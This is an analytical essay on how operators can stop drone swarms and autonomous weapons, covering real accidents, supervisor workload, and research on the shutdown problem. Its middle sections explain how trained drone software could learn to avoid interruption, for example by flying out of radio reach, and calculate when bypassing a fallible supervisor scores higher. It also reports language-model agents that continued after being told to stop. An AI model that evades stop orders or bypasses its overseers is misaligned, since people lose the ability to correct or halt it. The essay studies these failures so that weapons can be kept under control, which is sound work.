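Each participant did the task three times. One run had no delay. In another, orders took ten seconds to reach the robots and the robots' positions took ten seconds to reach the screen, so participants saw the effect of an order only after 20 seconds. The third run had the same delays, but the screen also showed the robots' predicted positions. The connectivity score in the table measures how well the swarm held together.

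| Average per run | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands issued | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With a delay, people gave fewer commands and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while "neglect benevolence", and consider the results strong support for it. The support is indirect, because the delayed swarms found fewer targets despite being better connected, and even with the predictive display they did no better than swarms with no delay. The experiment is better evidence that frequent commands make a swarm less cohesive than that waiting improves the outcome.

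In a companion paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, the same group reported that participants developed two equally successful strategies. Some gave the robots time to agree on a direction, while others focused on keeping them together. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* later defined the idea formally, and a student poster by Thome (2014) demonstrated it with small physical robots. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* argues that to time an order well, a supervisor needs to understand the swarm's present state and predict the order's effect, both of which are very difficult.

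These findings apply to orders that require coordination, such as regrouping or flying home together, and are no reason to delay an emergency stop. Walker's robots had a separate stop command that turned off their motors, and each robot could obey it without coordinating with the others. Verbruggen gives the example of a partly fragmented swarm that breaks up further because its operator keeps telling it to join together. A worried operator who switches between "return" and "hold" could cause the same problem.

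The findings also limit the advice to repeat an order until it gets through. Repetition is safe only if a second copy changes nothing. An order to switch off the motors is safe to repeat, but an order to hold position may not be if each copy makes the drone reset the hold point to its current location. A drone drifting in the wind would then settle a little further downwind with each copy.

### The Docklands drone show

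On 14 July 2023 a crew launched 500 unarmed drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and lost 427 of them in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from video and a recording of the control computer's screen. According to the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), each drone independently followed a stored series of timed waypoints. The drones, a proto-swarm in Verbruggen's terms, flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding collisions.

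The wind reached the drones' limit of 8 metres a second within about ten seconds of the launch command and later rose to more than twice that. The control computer displayed the wind speed, but neither pilot knew about the display, and it had no alarm. The recording shows how long it took them to stop the show:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot notices more than 50 drones out of position |
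| 18:31:11 | The drones automatically begin moving towards the show area |
| 18:31:36 | The copilot says to pause the show |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every connected drone |
| 18:32:30–18:32:50 | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The stop command at 18:31:43 did not arrive, although the radio was not at fault. The pilot corrected the mistake in five seconds, during which an attack drone flying at 40 metres a second would cover 200 metres.

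The second order made the drones switch to holding position, but their motors were too weak to keep them in place against the wind, and most of them sank slowly into the harbour. After the link failed, the pilot could no longer tell what most of them were doing, or select them to send another command. Several minutes later he had the copilot point the network's antennas towards the show area to try to reconnect.

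The other ways of stopping were also dangerous. The ATSB found that recalling all the drones at once would probably have caused many collisions. Landing them on the spot would have put them in the water. Cutting a drone's motors makes it fall, as the copilot did with one that had flown away. Pausing before 18:31:11 would have kept the drones above the launch site, where the pilot was already warning people that some might fall on them. The wind was the main cause of the losses, and stopping sooner might not have saved many drones.

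The ATSB is also investigating a similar accident that happened after Docklands, the loss of 89 drones during a display over Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026.

### Drone boats that stopped and one that started

In May 2025 the US Navy was launching about 30 drone boats running Anduril software when they rejected commands and automatically went idle. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* says that the boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise and that crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them in. The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril said that press reports about its failed tests covered only a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

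These boats did stop, and it is much better for an armed boat to idle than to continue an attack. But 30 motionless boats at night are a danger to shipping. If they had carried explosives, the towing crews would have had to approach each one without knowing whether its software would restart.

A boat did start unexpectedly in a separate test a few weeks later. A support boat was towing an autonomous craft made by BlackSea when the craft accelerated and capsized the support boat. Reuters reports that the captain was thrown into the water and rescued. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were…*, a blog post that reprints an account of the test, says the crews had set the drones' engines to neutral and turned off their autonomy mode for the tow. The craft's failure to stay stopped shows that a status report of "idle" does not prove a boat is safe to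 approach.

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled off California, and another hit it while officials were trying to fix the software. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching the motionless one at high speed. Reuters adds that the second boat vaulted over the first one's deck. The collision shows again that stopping can create a hazard. The moving boat failed to stop for an obstacle, but the published accounts do not establish whether its sensors missed the stalled boat or its software failed to react.

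Reuters attributes the towing accident and the collision to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. Its source is one unnamed person with direct knowledge, and the Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. If this explanation is right, an abort command in a fleet that combines several companies' products may pass correctly through the autonomy software but have no effect on another company's engine controller.

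### Making a swarm easier to stop

The most obvious remedy is a stop order that overrides every other message and stays in force until an operator releases it. Each drone should carry it out without a vote. The order also has to cancel the drones' targets so that no other drone takes them over. This would prevent several of the failures described above and would be easy to add, because it mostly requires software rules. It would not help with drones that the order cannot reach. Designers also have to decide what a drone should do when it stops. A quadcopter can hold its position in light wind, but a fixed-wing drone cannot hover and would have to circle at its own height to avoid the others.

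Limits stored on each drone, such as timers, geofences and authorisation leases, are the only remedy that works behind the hill without a new link. They still need generous margins. The Docklands drones would cut their own motors if they stayed outside their geofence, but a drone with its motors off keeps moving forward and drifts with the wind as it falls. The crew had left between 47 and 54 metres for this. The ATSB calculated that drones at the show's greatest planned height would have needed more than 100 metres at twice the wind limit.

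A limit on the whole swarm is harder to enforce than a limit on each drone. Suppose a commander wants no more than three strikes from 200 drones. If each drone has its own counter that allows one strike, the swarm could make 200 strikes, and a shared counter fails once the drones lose contact with one another. The commander could instead have three drones given an electronic permit before launch, with every drone programmed to attack only if it holds one. If the enemy shoots down a drone with a permit, the swarm loses a strike. Commanders may want the software to replace lost permits, but it might replace the permit of a drone that is intact but out of contact behind a hill, and the swarm could then make four strikes.

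Splitting a swarm into smaller groups limits how far any one failure can spread. Among 200 drones there are 19,900 pairs that might affect each other, while ten separate groups of 20 have only 1,900. A compromised drone could then mislead at most 19 others, provided that no group can take over another group's targets or relay its orders. Drones that have learned together how to coordinate would also need testing in the smaller groups. However, a group that loses its scouts can't borrow any from another group, and armies may need more operators. Putting one person in charge of all ten groups would save staff, but that person would have ten sets of replies to check during an emergency.

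Smaller groups also make recall safer. If drones land two seconds apart, 200 drones need almost seven minutes to land at one site. Ten groups of 20, each with its own landing site, would need 40 seconds.

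## Learned behaviour and the off-switch problem

A drone may fail to stop because an order gets lost, a rule is missing or the software misreads a scene. If the software learns by trial and error, training can also produce behaviour that makes the drone harder to stop. Researchers call this the off-switch problem or the shutdown problem. It can arise when software is trained to increase a score and its behaviour affects whether an operator interrupts it, even if the software has no malice or awareness.

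Suppose engineers train a drone's control software by reinforcement learning. The software tries out actions in a simulator, and those that lead to more points become more common. It earns 10 points for each target destroyed and can take either of two routes. On the open route, the simulated operator calls off half the attacks. The other route runs behind a ridge, where the operator's radio doesn't reach, and the software loses one point for the longer flight. The open route earns 5 points on average and the ridge route earns 9, so after enough practice the software flies the drone behind the ridge, even if it has no concept of an operator.

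The operator may have called off those attacks because the target turned out to be a bus, but the score counted only destroyed targets. If the score also subtracted 20 points for each bus destroyed, the ridge would become the worse route. But designers can't anticipate every reason for calling off an attack, so they provide a stop command.

The same incentive arises with many other scores. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a more formal version by Turner and colleagues, in which a system that has shut down has no further options, so shutting down is the best choice only under a very particular score. This argument concerns the best possible behaviour, which training may not find, though simple learners sometimes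 do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes software that collects coins on a small grid. A run lasts two moves unless the software steps on a button that adds three more. Standard learners often learn to press the button, because the longer run lets them collect both coins.

Rewarding a drone for obeying can also go wrong. If it earns points for every metre it flies towards home after a recall, it may learn to approach the landing site, back away and approach again. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes this kind of error, in which a system stays on to keep earning rewards for steps towards shutting down.

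### Which drone software can have the problem

A fixed vision network cannot learn to prevent an operator from stopping an attack. Its developers train it to label images correctly and then freeze it. In flight, it converts images into labels and positions. Interrupting an attack never affected its training score, and it has no way to influence the operator. It can still mistake a surrendering soldier for a rifleman, but that is a recognition error rather than learned resistance to being stopped.

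A policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions, such as steering or climbing. A policy trained in simulation can learn to avoid interruption, but only if stops occurred during training, they lowered its score, and some available action made them less likely. A policy that chooses routes has many ways to avoid being stopped. One that steers only the last 500 metres has far fewer, though it could learn to dive early and leave the operator less time. If the engineers freeze the policy before launch, it keeps any such behaviour but cannot learn new behaviour in flight.

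A language model that receives a goal in words and assigns tasks to several drones can have the off-switch problem for a different reason. It has learned about operators, radios and off switches from text, so it could produce a plan that works around an operator even if its developers never interrupted it in training. In tests and real use in 2025 and 2026, language-model agents sometimes went beyond their instructions or carried on after someone told them to stop, according to Thorstad, Scientific American and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Some cases look like ordinary faults. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an agent that kept trying to delete a user's emails because, the user said, it had lost her original instruction.

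### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the game, a robot is considering an action but does not know exactly how much a human would value the result. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows the action's true value, either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's goal is to produce as much value for the human as possible, so it also loses if its action is bad for the human.

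Suppose the action is an attack that is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The three choices have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect supervisor is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Deferring is worth 2 points more than acting because the supervisor blocks the bad attacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

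Real supervisors make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the attack is good or bad, deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*. That falls below 7 once *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%, and the robot then does better by bypassing the supervisor. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game in this way, using one probability for the robot's belief and another for the human's reliability. In the original version, the human errs mostly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

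The 18% figure combines two kinds of mistake. If the supervisor's only mistake is failing to block bad attacks, deferring is never worth less than 7, the value of acting alone. If his only mistake is blocking good attacks, acting alone becomes the better choice once he blocks more than 22% of them. It therefore takes needless stops to make bypassing him worthwhile. Jamming has the same effect if the robot must wait for approval. If a perfect supervisor's approvals fail to arrive a quarter of the time, deferring is worth 6.75, slightly less than acting alone.

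The threshold also depends heavily on the robot's confidence:

| Robot's estimate that the attack is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect supervisor | Acting is better if the supervisor errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Overconfidence is therefore dangerous. Suppose the robot's software reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, and the supervisor errs in 5% of cases. The robot would bypass the supervisor, even though deferring is actually worth about 8.5 and acting alone only 7.

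Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. If it put the chance of a good attack at 50%, it would value acting at −5. If it couldn't reach a supervisor, it would then switch itself off, even though the attack was worth 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even a robot that shares the human's goals to resist shutdown. A drone might, for instance, detect a launcher that its operator cannot see. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch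 Game* (2017) argues that the original game's assumptions about belief and human error are usually unrealistic, and extends the solution to any pattern of both.

The off-switch game does not describe a drone trained only to score hits, because the drone's software does not treat a stop order as evidence that the attack is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a robot treats the human as a random event, like lightning, waiting is never better than the best of its other choices. The game can therefore guide the design of new drones but is of little use for understanding existing ones. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is itself a credible warning, which a machine that cared about human preferences would heed. He doubts that the shutdown problem does much to support fears of human extinction, but this doubt matters less for a weapon, which can kill people if it misses a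 single stop order.

### Safe interruptibility

The off-switch game describes one decision by a finished machine, while *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how interruptions affect a machine that is still learning. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot has a reason to stay in, even though its owners value the outside work more.

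Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not prevent it from learning what would be best if nobody interrupted it again. It should neither avoid nor seek interruptions. Their method temporarily makes the learner follow a different policy, such as turning back, so that the interruption looks like the learner's own choice rather than part of the task.

Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose the operator makes the drone turn back halfway along the open route. Q-learning, a common algorithm, values the route using the best action available at that point, which is to continue. Its estimate stays near 10, and the drone still takes the open route. Sarsa, another algorithm, uses the action the drone took next, which was the forced turn. Its estimate falls towards 5, and the drone learns to fly behind the ridge. Orseau and Armstrong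 prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. After an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate with an action drawn from its normal policy instead of the forced one.

How engineers build the simulator also matters. If it ends the run with no points whenever the operator interrupts, even Q-learning will value the open route at 5.

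The proof for these two algorithms assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and unlimited exploration. A crashed drone cannot reach any other situation, though a simulator can reset it. To keep exploring, the learner must also ignore some stop commands at first and obey more over time. Under one schedule that meets the conditions, it could still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. That is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable in an armed drone, so the drone should finish learning before anyone arms it.

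Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of this result that covers a much wider range of environments, but it applies to an idealised learner that is too demanding for any computer to run. They leave open whether all algorithms can easily be made safe, and mention policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Engineers often train robots with policy search, so the question matters in practice.

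Safe interruptibility keeps past stops from distorting what a drone learns, but it does not guarantee that the drone will stop when ordered to. A drone that behaves as if no recall will come may choose a route over a crowded town, where a recall would leave it with nowhere safe to land. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that interruptions known in advance, which a machine should prepare for, may need a completely different solution.

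### When one machine learns from another's interruptions

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem gets harder when several machines learn together. In its example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the car behind. Both cars earn points for reaching their destination quickly and lose a few for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, although Bob has never interrupted it. Adam is then afraid to brake even in snow, although his brake still works. Similarly, a drone in a swarm might learn to fly so close to its neighbour that the operator could not stop the neighbour without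 causing a collision.

The original definition relied on each learner finding the best policy, but in a group, the best policy for one machine depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore use two different conditions. First, the machines must keep trying every action in every situation, however often people interrupt them. Second, for a given situation, set of actions and current estimates, the likelihood of interruption must not affect how a machine updates its estimates.

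Machines that observe one another's actions can meet both conditions with a suitable algorithm such as Q-learning, because they can connect a poor result with a neighbour's forced turn. But each machine then has to learn a value for every combination of actions. Twenty drones with five possible actions each have about 95 trillion combinations in every situation.

Machines that track only their own actions fail the test, even in a very simple game. Two machines each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if their choices match. Operators keep forcing the first to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. The first machine learns that 0 almost never earns a point, but it cannot detect that the second machine's interruptions are the cause.

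El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signalling every machine whenever someone interrupts one of them, and having them all discard what happened during that step. A simulator can easily provide the signal, but a drone learning in the field might miss it behind a hill. Larger swarms also discard more of their experience. If an operator interrupts each drone independently in 1% of steps, a 20-drone swarm discards 18% of its experience and a 200-drone swarm discards 87%. The proofs cover learners that store their estimates in a table, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

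### The drone that "killed its operator"

The best-known example of the off-switch problem in a weapon is a thought experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May 2023, according to PolitiFact. In the story, a drone trains in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator decides whether it may attack. When the operator sometimes says no, the drone kills the operator, because it "got its points by killing that threat", as Verdict quotes Hamilton.

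Hamilton had presented this as a real simulation, and the story spread widely. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek told Defense One (2023) that the service had not conducted any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces a notice the Society published on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the idea came from outside the military. He also said, "We've never run that experiment". The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved.

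The illustration omits that the drone gains from killing the operator only if it may attack whenever nobody says "no". If it needed a "yes" before each attack, killing the operator would end its chance of earning points. An authorisation lease also removes this incentive, because permission expires when the operator stops responding. A badly trained system might instead learn to obtain approvals it should not have, for example by reporting a bus as a missile launcher.

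Penalties are a weaker remedy. If the drone loses points for killing its operator, it can still gain by destroying the operator's radio mast. A penalty for ignoring any stop order covers more cases, but a drone that loses 1,000 points for disobeying still gains overall if the target is worth 1,200. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Designers would have to rank the stop order above every other goal. *The Law of Stop* argues for external controls that do not depend on the system's cooperation, such as limits set in advance on what it can do. In a drone, this could be a separate circuit that cuts power to the fuze. The circuit would still need to receive the order, so it would not help with a drone that had learned to fly behind the ridge.

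### Whether ordinary faults matter more

This problem seems unlikely to arise often in the drones now in use. Their image recognition, terrain matching and terminal guidance do not need to learn from an operator's interruptions. V2Us without a receiver cannot receive a stop command, so they have none to avoid. The documented failures at Docklands and in the American drone-boat tests also had ordinary causes. An armed force with a limited testing budget should therefore spend most of it on communications, preset limits and recognition.

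The objection is weaker for the next generation of drones. Developers who train policies or planners to maximise hits could create the problem without noticing. Training can also have the opposite effect. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make deference stable, but adds that no result yet settles the question.

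Even if drones don't learn in flight, their software can change in a similar way from one version to the next. Suppose a company tests two versions of its guidance software and keeps the one with more hits. One version breaks off 5% of its attacks when the image becomes unclear, while the other never does. The second will probably score more hits, but a hit count doesn't show whether other people were near the target. Repeated over several releases, this selection could make the drones less likely to stop. This is plausible because The Fourth Law already advertises its guidance module by its effect on hit rates.

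Engineers can fairly easily test in simulation whether a policy has learned to avoid interruption. They train one copy with interruptions and another without, then compare how the two fly when nobody interrupts. If the first copy spends 30% of its flights going behind a ridge that blocks the operator's signal, and the second does so on 10%, training has probably taught the first to avoid the signal. An investigator with a single wreck can't make this comparison, and so can't tell whether the drone had learned to fly behind a ridge or lost its signal there by chance.

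## How quickly a person can stop a failing weapon

On 17 April 1999 an American F-15E crew sent a guided weapon towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it using the picture from an infrared camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he said he was ditching the weapon and steered it into an empty field. Scharre retells the episode in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) as an example of a person acting as a fail-safe.

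A supervisor who wants to stop a weapon has to get through five steps, and this officer needed about nine seconds for all of them:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Believe it, even if the weapon's own display reports that all is well.
3. Have the authority to intervene, or reach someone who has it.
4. Act, which means finding the right control and using it correctly.
5. Wait for the action to take effect.

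He had only one weapon to watch, was already steering it, and did not have to ask anyone. The crew of the Docklands drone show did much worse with 500 drones. The copilot saw the problem but did not immediately say to pause the show, and that delay made up more than half of the time between the launch command and the first order that reached the drones.

### Watching one drone and watching thirty

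If a supervisor checks each drone in turn for three seconds, a full round of 20 drones takes a minute, and a fault that appears at a random moment goes unseen for about 30 seconds on average. With 100 drones, the average is two and a half minutes. A drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 6 kilometres in that time.

If each drone raises an alarm when something looks wrong, the supervisor can ignore the others. But some alarms are false, and each one takes time to check. The table assumes that each drone raises false alarms at random, once every ten minutes on average, and that the supervisor needs 20 seconds to deal with each one. The waits come from the standard formula for this kind of queue.

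| Drones | Share of time spent on false alarms | Average wait before the supervisor looks at a new alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 25 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 28 | 93% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A supervisor's attention fails abruptly as the number of drones rises. Someone who copes well with 20 drones and tolerably with 25 is overwhelmed at 30, and an armed force that tested him with 20 might not foresee this. He can shorten the queue of alarms by clearing each one after a glance, but then he is relying on the software he is supposed to check.

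Several real faults may also occur at once. If a software error affects 20 drones at the same time and the supervisor works through the alarms one by one, he takes more than six minutes to reach the last. He would do better to stop the whole group at the second or third alarm and investigate afterwards, if his orders allow it.

### How much damage a weapon does before someone stops it

In his report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre examines how dangerous autonomous weapons are when they fail, leaving aside whether they are lawful. He divides the risk into the probability that a weapon stops behaving as its operator intends and its "damage potential", the harm it can do before the operator corrects it. Damage potential depends on how destructive each attack is and what is nearby, how fast the weapon attacks, how far it can travel, how much ammunition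 it carries, and how long the correction takes.

In the simplest case, the number of wrong strikes is the rate of attack multiplied by the time it takes a person to intervene, up to the number of munitions. Suppose a fault sends every drone from a launcher to the wrong target. The launcher holds 100 one-way drones and releases five a minute, and each drone flies for three minutes before it strikes.

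| The crew stops the launcher after | Drones released | Already struck | Still in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 or 3 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 minutes | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Never | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If a stop command reaches only the launcher, every drone already released still strikes, so stopping after four minutes results in 20 strikes and stopping after 30 seconds results in two or three. If the crew can also abort drones in flight, stopping after four minutes results in five strikes.

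The crew may have no sign of the fault until the first drone hits something, three minutes after its release. Even if they then react within 30 seconds, they will already have launched 17 or 18 drones. Slowing the launch would reduce that number more than reacting faster would. The crew could release five drones, wait to see what they hit, and then release the rest. This adds about three minutes to the attack and limits the damage from a fault present at the start to five strikes. It does not help with a fault that appears later. Pausing after every five drones would, but the attack would then take 80 minutes instead of 23.

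Stock exchanges already use automatic pauses. Scharre describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes while trading programs reacted to one another. American regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when a price falls too fast. He notes that no regulator can halt both sides in a war, so each armed force has to build such limits into its own weapons.

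He also compares four weapons that could share the same radar-seeking sensor, and therefore the same fault. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, and a crew that sees one go astray can choose not to fire another. A Harpy searches a wide area for hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A reusable drone with several missiles and no link to an operator would be the worst of the four, because it could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If the same drone needed a person's approval before each shot, the damage it could do would fall to roughly that of the HARM.

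This argument is about the consequences of failure more than its probability. An autonomous weapon that fails once in 1,000 missions and makes 20 wrong strikes each time does twice as much harm on average as a supervised one that fails once in 100 and makes one wrong strike. If the autonomous weapon failed only once in 5,000 missions, it would do less harm than the supervised one. Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons may fail less often, but he worries more about rare disasters, because a software flaw in one weapon is probably in every other weapon of that type. He argues that people are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

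### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

That last claim seems weaker when Scharre's main military example is examined closely. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot, a highly automated air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, the Patriot software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator,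 named in the Ministry's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) as Kevin Main and David Williams.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Several of them explain why the crew did not doubt the symbol on the screen:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have, so an ordinary landing approach could match them.
- The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training did not focus on spotting false alarms.
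- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew depended on a radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
- The battery lacked the codes for one of the two IFF modes in use. In the other mode the Tornado did not reply, probably because its IFF had lost power without any warning in the cockpit.

The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. A person decided to fire, and the inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

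The American investigation placed less blame on the Patriot. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, reports its finding that the failed IFF led to the misidentification and that the crew followed existing procedures. The British inquiry also found that the crew followed the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes. The British account is more useful because it explains how one broken device on the aircraft could be enough to kill two people.

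Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and destroyed it with a missile, killing no one. The army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches, but a second fatal shootdown followed on 2 April. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier when two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The command centre had to launch quickly, according to the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which gives no exact decision time. The centre ordered one battery to launch status, and the battery fired a missile that killed White. According to Scharre, the battery was in automatic-fire mode, so readying it was the same as ordering it to fire, and the operator had either forgotten this or never knew.

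Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that operators at both batteries and the command centre had mistaken White's jet for a missile. Scharre, who corresponded with the army researcher John Hawley, writes that the missile track was false, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, and that the interceptor may have found the jet nearby. A press report in the AI Incident Database supports the idea of false tracks, as it says Patriot operators' screens sometimes showed incoming missiles that did not exist.

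On either account, three groups of people made the same mistake within a short time. People do vary, as Scharre says, but these people had similar equipment and training, and the command centre relied on what the batteries reported. A second supervisor adds little protection if he sees the same wrong symbol as the first.

Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties, so the rate was about one per 20,000 sorties. The first figure matters to a commander deciding whether to trust a Patriot that is about to fire, and the second to a pilot deciding whether to fly near one.

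Scharre argues that human control kept these accidents from multiplying, and that a Patriot its operators couldn't stop could have shot down many more aircraft. This is plausible for the Tornado, because the broad criteria would have matched other landing aircraft, though each would also have needed an IFF that wasn't responding. The shootdowns are weaker evidence about modern AI, because the Patriot followed fixed rules that engineers could read. After the war, they could find the rule that failed and tighten it. With a trained neural network, they might not find any single rule to correct.

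### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, an army training ground in the Northern Cape. The gun, an Oerlikon with two 35-millimetre barrels, swung round and fired at soldiers near it.

Early press reports asked whether a computer had taken control of the gun, a reasonable question because guns of this type can be aimed by a fire-control computer. The accident still appears in lists of killings by robots. The South African military's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a small metal pin that had sheared. If that is right, a gun with no software could have failed the same way. Even if a computer was responsible, the fault would have been in conventional control software, and nothing suggests that the gun had selected soldiers as targets.

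Lohatla is better evidence about speed. Each of the two barrels on such a gun can fire about 550 rounds a minute, which gives a combined rate of about 18 a second. A soldier with his hand beside an emergency switch might need two seconds to understand what was happening and press it, and the gun could fire 37 rounds in that time. No realistic supervisor is fast enough to prevent this, so a solid block that keeps the barrels from turning towards friendly troops would work better, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem.

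### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

The Patriot crew had a minute and still fired, partly because they had learned to trust the system. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its record justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on it less. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both in a task much like the Patriot crew's.

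The study surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with seven or ten seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then got advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and the instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing.

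People changed their answers 23% of the time. With advice from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who had done well during practice changed their answers less often.

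These rates include changes after good advice as well as bad, so a low rate is not necessarily better. A person who ignores every warning never shows automation bias but is useless as a supervisor. A more informative measure, for participants who had done badly in practice, compares changes from a wrong answer to a right one with changes from right to wrong. About half of the changes were improvements among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

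Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. Their volunteers looked at ambiguous images, sorted enemies from civilians and decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

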